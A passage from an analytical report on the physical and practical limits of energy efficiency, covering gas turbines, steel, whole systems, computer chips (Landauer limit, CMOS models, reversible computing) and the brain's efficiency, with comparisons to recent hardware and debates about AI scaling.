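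Better materials may still help. Alhart (2016), in *Keeping Guinness On Speed Dial*, describes GE's plan to reach 65 per cent efficiency with ceramic composites, which tolerate more heat than metal and which the company had been developing for over thirty years. Gülen's *Étude on Gas Turbine Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2015) had found little support for that target in existing technology, and eleven years later the record is still below it. The National Academies' *Advanced Technologies for Gas Turbines* (2020) recommends aiming for 70 per cent but rates the technical risk as high because success may require revolutionary technology. A superintelligence might well find such technology sooner than people would. Going from 64.18 to 70 per cent would yield 9 per cent more electricity from the same gas.

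Bringing older plants closer to the best ones is easier. Cook (2026), in *GE Vernova Executes Upgrade, Outage Work at Coryton Power Plant*, reports that new parts in two turbines at an 800-megawatt British plant raised its efficiency by 2.46 per cent and its capacity by 85 megawatts. The upgrade added about a tenth to the plant's capacity without any new discovery.

### Steel

Steel figures describe a whole industry, so they are harder to interpret than a test at one plant. The industry association worldsteel reports that making a tonne of steel took about 50 gigajoules (GJ) in the 1960s and 20.95 GJ in 2024, a fall of 58 per cent.

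Almost none of that fall is recent. In worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators Report 2025* (2025), the energy used per tonne of steel was 20.10 GJ in 2007 and reached its lowest point, 19.53 GJ, in 2018. It rose to 21.03 GJ in 2021 and stayed nearly flat through 2024, so a tonne of steel took slightly more energy in 2024 than in 2007.

Dividing 20.95 GJ per tonne by the theoretical minimum of 8.62 GJ for steel from pure ore gives a remaining factor of 2.4. This ratio is approximate, mainly because it treats all steel as if it came from ore. Part of the world's steel comes from scrap, which needs just 1.27 GJ per tonne to melt. If scrap supplied 30 per cent of the metal, the minimum for the mix would be about 6.4 GJ per tonne and the remaining factor would be 3.3.

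The average also depends on how much steel is made from scrap. If ore-based plants use 24 GJ per tonne and scrap-based plants use 9, raising the ore-based share of production from 75 to 80 per cent lifts the average from 20.25 to 21 GJ, even though no plant has become less efficient. A shift of that size could account for nearly all of the rise since 2007. The companies in the 2024 figures made 51 per cent of the world's steel. Most of them report voluntarily, so changes in which companies take part could also move the average.

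The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the steelworks. Mining, preparing and transporting raw materials account for about 10 per cent of the total energy on the blast-furnace route and about 5 per cent on the electric one. The analyst can count the electricity a furnace uses, or the fuel burned to generate it, which is 2.5 times as much if the power station is 40 per cent efficient. Steelworks also burn gases from their own ovens and furnaces, which typically cover more than 60 per cent of a plant's energy needs. If a plant sells some of that gas or turns it into electricity for the grid, the analyst has to decide how much energy to attribute to the steel.

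The steel industry as a whole has more room to save energy than its blast furnaces, which Fruehan and colleagues found close to their practical minimum energy use. The additional savings would come from the steps before and after the furnace and from older, less efficient plants. Worldsteel expects medium-term savings to come from bringing the best available technology to all plants.

The steel industry kept growing even though its energy efficiency stalled. World output rose by more than a third, from about 1,350 million tonnes in 2007 to 1,849 million in 2025. China's output grew about eightfold between 2000 and 2020, to more than half of the world total. China did this by building many steelworks, most of which used well-established methods.

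### Rates of improvement

In *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), the energy scholar Vaclav Smil calculated long-run rates of improvement to correct the expectation that everything will progress as fast as microchips have.

| Technology | Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam turbogenerators, efficiency | 20th century | 1.5% |
| The same, ending with combined-cycle plants | 1900–2000 | 1.8% |
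| Steel, energy per tonne | 1950–2010 | 1.7% |
| Indoor lighting, lumens per watt | 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
| New American cars, miles per gallon | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
| US corn, yield | since 1950 | 2% |

Most of his rates fall between 1.5 and 3 per cent a year, roughly a tenth of the rate for chips. He also notes that the speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6 per cent a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958 and has hardly changed since.

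A long-run average can hide such a halt. At 1.8 per cent a year, gas plants would go from Keadby's 64 per cent to the 76 per cent ideal in less than ten years. But their record efficiency has risen by only about 0.4 per cent a year since 2011, and steel has not improved since 2007. Smil's rates for these two technologies therefore no longer hold, as one would expect if the technologies were nearing practical limits.

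Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT seem to have found the opposite in *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008). They collected more than a century of data on storing, transporting and converting energy. To allow for changes of method, they tracked the best available performance at each function, whichever device delivered it. Energy technologies improved by 3 to 13 per cent a year, compared with 19 to 37 per cent for information technologies. Steady exponential growth fitted the data well, and only one of their fourteen measures showed clear signs of levelling off.

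When individual devices leveled off, others continued the trend. For example, high-voltage direct current did so after alternating-current transmission lines showed signs of saturation. Lithium batteries similarly overtook lead-acid ones in energy stored per kilogram.

Koh and Magee's result is compatible with Smil's because most of their measures are not efficiencies. They tracked quantities such as watts per kilogram of engine, which no physical law caps at 100 per cent. Engine power per kilogram grew by 5.3 per cent a year, or about 500-fold between 1881 and 2002. They report that the efficiency of heat engines grew by 1.3 per cent a year, which would amount to less than a fivefold gain over the same 121 years. A modern jet engine extracts a few times as much work from its fuel as a Victorian steam engine did, but it can lift an airliner because it is far more powerful for its weight.

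However, their evidence against saturation could miss a recent slowdown, because an exponential curve fitted to a hundred years of data barely changes if progress slows in the last ten or fifteen. Their data also end around 2005, before the stall in steel.

Koh and Magee suggest that information technology improves faster because engineers can divide it into parts and work on each separately. In an engine, changing one part alters the heat, vibration and forces on the others, so designers have to rework them. If that explanation is right, an AI that could redesign all the parts of an engine together might speed up progress considerably. Koh and Magee say they have not ruled out other explanations, such as stronger demand for information technology.

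### From devices to whole systems

A device can be almost perfect and still sit inside a system that wastes most of its energy. Take a factory that pumps water up to a tank, with electricity from a gas-fired power station. These illustrative figures follow 100 units of fuel energy to the water:

| Step | Share passed on | Energy left |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | 50% | 50 |
| Grid | 94% | 47 |
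| Motor | 95% | 44.7 |
| Pump | 75% | 33.5 |
| Valve that holds back excess flow | 65% | 21.8 |
| Friction in the pipes | 70% | 15.2 |

Only 15 of the 100 units of fuel end up lifting water. A perfect motor would raise that to 16. Replacing the valve would save more, because it restricts the flow while the motor runs at full speed. Electronics can control the flow instead by slowing the motor. Friction losses also fall roughly with the fifth power of pipe diameter, so pipes 20 per cent wider lose about 60 per cent less energy to friction. With both changes, the factory could lift the same water with its existing motor and pump using about 53 units of fuel instead of 100, leaving aside small losses in the electronics.

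Cullen and Allwood (2010), at the University of Cambridge, made a similar calculation for the world's energy use in *Theoretical efficiency limits for energy conversion devices*. They traced energy from fuels through conversion devices, sorted the losses by cause, and estimated an overall efficiency of 11 per cent. This matches the ninefold theoretical room for improvement in Cullen's 2009 work.

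In *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency*, Paoli and Cullen estimate how efficient engineers could make energy conversion devices in practice. For some devices, including jet engines and boilers, they modelled performance with each design parameter at its best attainable value. For others, such as motors and piston engines, they estimated how far engineers could reduce each loss. They also required the improved machines to deliver as much energy per second for their size as present ones, because even a perfectly efficient engine is no use in a car if it is too large to fit.

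Paoli and Cullen applied these limits to the United Kingdom's energy use in 2013. The devices that consumers and firms used were 69 per cent efficient on average and could reach 88 per cent. This would save 25 per cent of the energy supplied to users, or a factor of 1.3. Replacing every device with the best model on the market would save about 16 per cent, well over half of that saving. They conclude that for most technologies, adopting the best existing equipment matters more than research to improve it.

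The largest potential savings were in transport. Road transport could use 51 per cent less energy, while industry could use only 8 per cent less. Petrol engines in road vehicles turned 15 to 23 per cent of their fuel's energy into motion at the wheels, against a technical limit of 56 to 62 per cent.

The two studies report device efficiencies of 11 and 69 per cent because they use different measures and cover different devices. Paoli and Cullen, who report the higher figure, measure how much of the fuel's heat a boiler puts into the water, which is close to 100 per cent. Cullen and Allwood compare the energy a device uses with the least that physics requires, and by this stricter measure a household boiler is only about 15 per cent efficient. Their 2010 study also includes power stations, which the later one leaves out. Both studies come from the same research group, and their figures can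 be used to argue either that technology is near its limits or that it is far from them.

Neither study covers passive systems such as houses and cars. For these, Cullen, Allwood and Borgstein built simple engineering models in *Reducing energy demand* (2011) and changed each design feature to the best value they considered practically achievable. This cut the modelled energy use by 73 per cent, or a factor of 3.7, the same saving Cullen had reported in 2009. Better engines and boilers would add to that saving.

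Multiplying 3.7 by the 1.3 from Paoli and Cullen gives roughly five, which would mean that people could get the same warmth, light and travel from about a fifth of the energy. This estimate is crude because one number is for the world and the other is for Britain. Based on it, Murphy's factor of two looks reasonable for machines but too low for the systems around them.

Much of the difference depends on what people will accept. Drivers notice a smaller car but not a better motor, and a country's old houses take years to insulate. An agent that built its own factories and machines from scratch would have fewer of these difficulties and could design the whole system around the task.

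Sorted by remaining factor, the main uses of energy fall into three groups:

- **Less than two:** the best gas plants, wind turbines, motors, pumps, air conditioners and ammonia plants, and silicon solar cells as long as they have one junction.
- **Two to five:** average steelworks, aluminium smelters, typical LED lamps, petrol engines on the road, and solar cells measured against the limit for all designs.
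- **More than ten:** heating for badly insulated buildings, city travel by car, and computer chips.

Heating shows how ordinary equipment can produce such a large factor. An old house might need 150 kilowatt-hours of heat per square metre each year, which takes about 167 kilowatt-hours of gas in a 90 per cent efficient boiler. A house built to the German Passivhaus standard needs at most 15 kilowatt-hours of heat. A heat pump can supply that with 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which a gas-fired power station generates from about 10 kilowatt-hours of gas. The second house is as comfortable as the first on about a seventeenth of the fuel, and builders can already buy all the equipment and materials it needs.

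### Cost, building time and labour

A technology can become much more useful after its energy efficiency has stopped rising. Between 2010 and 2020, a typical solar panel's efficiency rose from about 15 to 20 per cent, while the price per watt fell by about 90 per cent. In the United States, making a tonne of steel took around ten hours of labour in the early 1980s and takes about two today, partly because mills that melt scrap replaced older works.

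The power an engine delivers per dollar was the only measure that levelled off in Koh and Magee's data, and it had improved very little in sixty years. They suspect this is because buyers and regulators wanted quieter, cleaner engines with better fuel economy, which cost more to make.

Building times vary widely even for similar plants. *Speed as Strategy* (Larson, 2026) describes how Siemens Energy and Elsewedy Electric built the 1,179-megawatt Rabigh gas plant in Saudi Arabia in 14 months, to be ready for a summer electricity shortage. The smaller Keadby 2 plant took from August 2018 to March 2023. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Keadby's end date marks the formal handover, while Rabigh's 14 months run from the contract to first fire, when a turbine first burns fuel. In a follow-up, *Beyond the Contract* (Larson, 2026), the project's leaders attribute the speed to choices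 about logistics, labour and safety. A very capable AI could improve this kind of planning, which thermodynamics does not limit.

Factory capacity for making turbines is at present a tighter constraint than turbine efficiency. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that demand exceeds supply, so the three largest manufacturers are expanding production and an Italian competitor has returned to the American market. A perfect combined-cycle plant would produce 18 per cent more electricity than Keadby 2 from the same gas. Doubling annual turbine deliveries would add far more electricity, provided there was enough gas to run the turbines.

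## Engineering models of how efficient computer chips can become

Computer chips have far more room to improve than turbines or steelworks. A chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so engineers measure its efficiency in operations per joule instead of as a percentage. A calculation has no fixed energy content, but the heat a chip must release while it works limits its efficiency.

### The Landauer limit

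In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived a minimum for that heat from the rule that also limits heat engines, which is that total entropy never falls. Suppose a circuit resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. The surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy, and at temperature T that takes an amount of heat equal to

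kT ln 2

At 300 K this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

The limit applies to erasing information, which ordinary chips do constantly. An AND gate, a basic building block of chips, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, any of three input pairs could have produced that result, and the output doesn't show which one did. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch et al., 2016) notes that most processors discard many bits in each clock cycle, up to one for every gate.

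Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) add in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that the limit holds only for a computer that reuses its memory. A machine with an endless supply of blank memory could keep every intermediate result and erase nothing. But blank memory is a resource, and preparing it uses energy somewhere else.

Cooling a chip saves less energy than the Landauer formula suggests, because the refrigerator also uses energy. At 4 K the Landauer limit is 75 times lower than at 300 K, but a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 K to 300 K, so the minimum total energy is the same. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that works at about 4 K and uses an estimated five times the limit at that temperature to flip. If its refrigerator uses 500 joules for each joule it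 removes, as real ones typically do, each flip uses about 30 times the room-temperature limit. That would still be far less than today's chips use, though the estimate covers a single memory bit and not a full computer.

### Switches, wires and leakage

Nearly all chips use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch by moving electric charge on and off tiny electrodes. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) tried to estimate, to within an order of magnitude, how efficient such chips could become. They considered operations on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Many AI models can work with such low precision, and 4-bit operations use less energy than 16-bit or 32-bit ones.

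The estimate starts with the energy needed to switch one transistor. A chip that spent only kT ln 2 on each switch would be useless, because random thermal motion would scramble its data. The chance that heat carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when E equals kT ln 2. The H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, a barrier of 40 kT would allow about 60 errors per second, and a barrier of 60 kT about one every three months. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch, or roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. (They give the cost of storing a bit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the difference is tiny compared with the reliability margin.)

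Each operation also takes many switches. A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, totaling 368 transistors. A tighter design might need 300. In practical chips, only about a tenth of the transistors switch in a given cycle, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation. The maximum is 3,000, if control circuitry raises the transistor count tenfold and every transistor switches each cycle. Existing chips use far more transistors than the arithmetic requires. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, while a 16-bit multiplier would need only about 4,800.

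Wires use energy because they have to fill with charge before the voltage at the far end changes. The energy per operation is

C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance per metre (how much charge a metre of wire holds for each volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation and V is the voltage.

Lowering the voltage saves the most energy, because energy use is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 volts would cut it by a factor of 49. In theory transistors can still switch at 0.036 volts, but the current through an "on" transistor would then be only about four times the current through an "off" one, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the lower voltage saved. Capacitance is harder to reduce, and it barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Better insulation around the wires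 could lower it by a factor of four at most. Spacing the wires further apart would also help, but signals would take longer to arrive, and even light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100.

Leakage is the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off. In the early 2000s, the industry predicted in its roadmap that leakage would soon account for most of a chip's energy use. An H100 with the leakage typical of older transistors would lose 520 watts to it. Around 2010, manufacturers began to reshape transistors by wrapping the controlling electrode around a raised fin, and leakage fell by a factor of ten thousand or more. Ho and colleagues therefore leave leakage out of their final sum.

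These are the ranges they used:

| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

A computer program repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and added the energy for switches to the energy for wires. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, or about 2 × 10^-16 joules per operation, which is some 70,000 times the energy needed to erase one bit.

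At the middle of each range, a switch uses about 60 times the Landauer limit and an operation takes 300 switches, so the switches use about 18,000 times the limit per operation. The wires add about 19,000, bringing the total to about 37,000. The simulation's figure of 70,000 is roughly twice that because, in any one draw, either the switches or the wires may use far more energy than their midpoint, and that part then makes up most of the total.

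The paper misstates the range for wires alone as 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule, because those figures come from multiplying by V instead of V². With V², the range is 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The error does not seem to have affected the main result, an average of 4.7 × 10^15 for wires and switches together. That average is higher than the middle of the printed range for wires alone, 4.4 × 10^15, and a chip that uses energy for both wires and switches could not be more efficient than the wires alone would allow.

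To compare their limit with the H100, which works with 16-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit becomes 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so its efficiency could improve about 207-fold, with a range of about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold within one standard deviation.

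If chips became 200 times as efficient, a data centre with a fixed electricity supply could run 200 times as many copies of the same AI model. No turbine or motor could improve by a similar factor. The 200-fold limit applies to only one method of computing and excludes chips that compute with light, chips that do arithmetic inside the memory, and reversible designs. However, a whole computer might stop well short of the limit, because the wire estimate covers only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, not the much longer path to main memory.

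### How much of the factor of 200 remains

Chips have achieved very little of the possible efficiency gain since 2023. Rubin, NVIDIA's new generation for 2026, has a peak rate of about 4 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second and draws roughly 2 kilowatts. That is 2 × 10^12 operations per joule, 1.4 times the H100's figure, and could still improve by a factor of about 145 before reaching the limit. For 4-bit numbers, Rubin's peak is 35 to 50 × 10^15 operations per second, depending on the type of work. Its 4-bit efficiency could still improve by a factor of 190 to 270 before reaching the limit of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule.

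Efficiency gains have also slowed. NVIDIA's V100 chip of 2017 performed about 0.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. Efficiency rose by 28 per cent a year from the V100 to the H100 of 2022, and by about 9 per cent a year from the H100 to Rubin. If chips can become 145 times more efficient, they would reach that limit in about 20 years at the earlier rate and almost 60 at the later one.

Users have nevertheless gained much more than 9 per cent a year, because they switched to numbers with fewer bits. Someone who moves from 16-bit work on an H100 to 4-bit work on Rubin gets 12 to 18 times as many operations per joule. Accuracy suffers little. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the language model DeepSeek-R1, run at 4 bits, stayed within about 1 per cent of its 8-bit scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. But designers can halve the number of bits only twice more, from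 4 to 2 and then to 1.

Engineers are still developing better transistors. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) describes an IBM technology that stacks transistors vertically and fits nearly 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail. IBM says the technology is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than its 2021 technology and could reach the market in about five years. Spread over the five years between the two announcements, that gain is up to 11 per cent a year, close to the recent rate of improvement for AI chips.

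Energy efficiency has mattered less to chip buyers than the price of the chips. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost around $3,000. Even perfect efficiency would have saved a buyer at most a tenth of the total cost. The limit on energy efficiency becomes important once chips get much cheaper, or once developers cannot get enough electricity at any price.

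### Chips at the Landauer limit

In a Forethought research note they describe as rough, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill take the factor of 200, about two orders of magnitude, as the improvement still possible within current technology. They then estimate how efficient a chip could be at the Landauer limit. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it must erase 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the limit, a joule can erase 3 × 10^20 bits, enough for 3 × 10^19 operations. That is about 6.5 orders of magnitude more than the 10^13 operations per joule they give for chips in early 2025.

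The count of 10 erasures is right for an ideal computer but much too low for a chip built from ordinary gates. An 8-bit multiplier of the usual design contains 64 AND gates, each of which produces an intermediate bit that the next calculation overwrites. Scaling the switch counts of Ho and colleagues up to 8 bits gives 120 to 12,000 switches per operation. Even if each switch used only the Landauer limit of energy, the chip's efficiency would be between 3.5 and 5.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 baseline. Including the reliability margin reduces the gain to between 1 and 4.5 orders, before counting the energy used by the wires.

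Demaine and colleagues faced the same uncertainty with a 2014 Intel processor. They estimated that a 64-bit computation on it discards at least 64 bits, the number erased by overwriting one register, and at most one bit for each of the chip's 4.3 billion transistors. They expected the actual number to fall between these two estimates, which differ by almost eight orders of magnitude.

To get down to 10 erasures, a circuit would have to undo its intermediate results instead of overwriting them and recover most of the energy held in its switches and wires. This amounts to reversible computing inside every operation. The estimate of six orders of magnitude is therefore compatible with physics, but it applies to a different kind of machine from any chip now on sale. The estimate of two orders is better supported for conventional chips.

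### Memory traffic and the end of easy gains

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks even a 100-fold improvement is out of reach in practice. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that the difficulty is moving data to where the chip needs it. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but large memories must be farther from the arithmetic units, which makes them slower. He writes that designers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations per second, but its memory could not supply data fast enough.

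The energy figures that Ho and colleagues collected support him on this. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations, so a chip spends most of its energy fetching data unless it uses each number hundreds of times. Training an AI model allows a lot of this reuse, but answering a single user's question, one word at a time, allows very little.

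Dettmers also argues that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have made one-off improvements, such as adding specialised units for multiplying matrices, speeding up memory, and moving to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expected the remaining gains, from arranging chips better within racks and data centres, to run out in 2026 or 2027. Because each further step in AI performance takes exponentially more resources, he thought AI systems would keep growing for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

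He therefore rejects the idea of superintelligence altogether. Any system that tried to improve itself would face the same rising costs, so he expects it to fill gaps in existing technology without advancing the state of the art. He even says a superintelligence would not speed up the development of faster memory chips.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), says that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that the share is often below 10 per cent when models answer users. Fu also points out that the models then in use had been trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest hardware.

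Using existing chips fully would raise their output fivefold in training and more than tenfold in answering users. These are upper bounds, since no real program keeps every unit busy. The gain per joule would be smaller than the gain per chip, because a busy arithmetic unit draws more electricity than an idle one. Many of the units are idle because they are waiting for data, so the unused capacity Fu describes is largely the memory problem Dettmers describes. Fu and Dettmers disagree about whether better software can solve it.

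The two debated this in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a January episode of The MAD Podcast. According to the episode's summary, Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, the short programs that control how a chip moves data and does its arithmetic. Few programmers can write kernels well. If AI systems can do this work, they can get more performance from existing chips without waiting for a new factory.

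Events in 2026 support part of what each of them said. Dettmers was right that GPUs were improving slowly at the same precision, though his date of 2018 is too early, since efficiency more than tripled between the V100 and the H100. He was also right that the largest recent gains came from using fewer bits per number, which cannot go much further. But AI models kept improving fast throughout 2026, so the one-year version of his forecast has failed. The two-year version runs until the end of 2027.

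One of the methods Fu recommended, training with 4-bit numbers, has worked. NVIDIA reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, was 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. This speedup doesn't show how far chip utilisation can rise, and progress in 2026 also came from larger data centres and better training methods.

Dettmers's claim about superintelligence is much less well supported than his claims about GPUs. It assumes that current designs are close to the physical optimum, but the model by Ho and colleagues gives a gap of about two orders of magnitude for the chips themselves. Slow progress by human engineers is some evidence that the remaining steps are hard, but not that they are impossible or that a far more capable designer would need as long.

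### Reversible computing

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing information. It needs logic gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. Running the gate again on its outputs restores the original inputs.

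A whole program can work the same way. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, saves a copy of the final answer, and runs the program backwards until its working memory is blank again. Demaine and colleagues show that this can take a lot of memory. A standard method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of 1,000 places stores about a million numbers, and its fully reversible version stores about a billion. For another method for the same problem, they found a partly reversible version that needs almost no extra memory and erases only about a thousandth as many bits.

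Reversible logic alone would save almost nothing in a present-day chip, because the Landauer limit accounts for such a small part of the energy it uses. The larger saving comes from recovering the charge on switches and wires. An ordinary chip connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and later drains it to ground, which turns all the stored energy into heat. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the heat is only about

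(RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance of the path and C is here the total capacitance of the wire. The rest of the energy flows back to the power supply, which can use it again for the next operation. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. It works only with reversible logic, because the circuit needs to know what value a wire holds in order to lower its voltage gently.

The formula also shows the price. Taking twice as long over each operation halves its heat. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, explains the trade-off in an article by FirstPrinciples. A chip at half speed uses a quarter of the energy per second, so two of them do the work of one fast chip for half the electricity. Applied to the price and running cost of an H100, and assuming an ideal adiabatic chip at the same price with no leakage, the trade looks like this:

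| Speed of each chip | Chips needed | Price of the chips | Electricity over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| One-half | 2 | $60,000 | $1,500 |
| One-tenth | 10 | $300,000 | $300 |
| One-hundredth | 100 | $3,000,000 | $30 |

At these prices, slowing chips down to save electricity would not be worthwhile. Using twice as many chips at lower speed would save money only if each cost less than $1,500. Costs could fall, because slower chips run cooler and could be packed more tightly, and a firm that made its own chips would avoid the profit margin that makes up much of an H100's price. But slower operations also leak current for longer, so below some speed a chip would waste more energy through leakage than it saved by slowing down.

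The prototypes are at a very early stage. Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that swings the voltage up and down like a pendulum. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test it used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a set of capacitors, at 500 million cycles per second. It doesn't explain these factors clearly, but they make sense as the energy a conventional circuit would have used divided by the energy Ice River used. A factor of 1.41 would then mean a saving of 29 per cent, which is consistent with the Science News figure.

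Vaire had hoped for somewhat more. Its simulations had predicted a factor of two, and in May 2025 it told Kahn (2025), a journalist at *Fortune*, that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the power supply and deliberately kept the logic simple. A second chip is supposed to compete with conventional ones on speed, energy and size. Vaire's news list for 2026 includes no measurements from that chip, only profiles, a podcast and an award for Earley.

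A factor of 1.4 is less than IBM expects from its next generation of ordinary transistors. Ice River also uses a manufacturing process more than a decade old, so a modern conventional chip would easily beat it. But the test showed that a working chip can recover more energy than its recovery circuit consumes, which researchers had been trying to achieve since the 1990s. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

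Vaire believes that all computing will be reversible in 15 years, and its entry for a trade conference, AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing*, promises a path to commercial chips this decade. Physics doesn't rule this out, but the company has to get from a factor of 1.4 to ten or more, and chips have to become cheap enough that buyers prefer many slow ones to a few fast ones. A superintelligence could probably shorten the design work, but it would still need factories to make the extra chips.

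## Comparisons with the brain and trends in software efficiency

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a hundredth of what NVIDIA's Rubin chip draws. Over thirty years it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $500 at ten cents each. Any physical limit on intelligence per joule must therefore allow at least human-level thought on 20 watts, so physics doesn't require a machine to use more.

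The brain's example doesn't show how much more efficient than the brain a machine could be. Engineers who matched the brain's efficiency could still improve on it many times over if the brain is far from the physical limit, but if it is close, they would already have made most of the improvement that physics allows.

### Two calculations of the brain's limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. He reasoned that a nerve signal lets thousands of ions flow through the cell's membrane, and the cell then has to pump them back. Jacob Cannell, a graphics and AI programmer, quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and calls it badly mistaken. In an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*, he had calculated that the brain is within about a factor of ten of its limit.

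Cannell first estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second. It has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, and each handles a signal about once every two seconds. He counts each signal as one to ten multiplications because the synapse scales the signal by the strength of the connection.

Cannell then works out the least energy one multiplication can take. A synapse represents a number by an amount of electric charge, which varies at random. The variation grows with the square root of the number of charged particles, so telling 256 levels apart, as an 8-bit number requires, takes about 256² = 65,536 particles. He rounds this up to 100,000 and allows about 0.1 electronvolts for each, five or six times the Landauer limit, as a margin against errors. This comes to about 10^-15 joules per multiplication, or 0.1 to 1 watt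 for the whole brain.

Wiring adds about another watt to the minimum. Cannell models a nerve fibre as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that use energy every time they pass on a bit. His figures imply about a million kilometres of fibre, carrying 10 bits per second. The minimum for synapses and wiring together is then 1 to 2 watts, and he puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts.

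The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in April 2023 with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and discards them erases 16 bits. At the Landauer limit of 0.02 electronvolts per bit, that takes 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's figure is about 6,000. Holding a bit securely takes more energy than the Landauer limit, but a circuit can in principle recover the surplus when it erases the bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

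Applied to the same 10^15 multiplications per second, the two approaches give very different results:

| | Cannell | DaemonicSigil |
|---|---|---|
| Least energy per multiplication | about 6,000 eV | 0.32 eV |
| Least energy per second for all multiplications | 1 W | 0.00005 W |
| Least energy per second for wiring | 1 W | none |
| The brain's 20 W as a multiple of the minimum | 10 | about 400,000 |

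The 400,000 is close to Yudkowsky's half a million. The disagreement comes from the kind of machine each writer allows, so it doesn't have to be about how much the brain computes. DaemonicSigil's minimum requires reversible computing. In the discussion below the reply, Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which include the brain, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, the brain could be both ten times above the limit for conventional computers and 400,000 times above the limit for reversible ones.

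### Problems with the smaller figure

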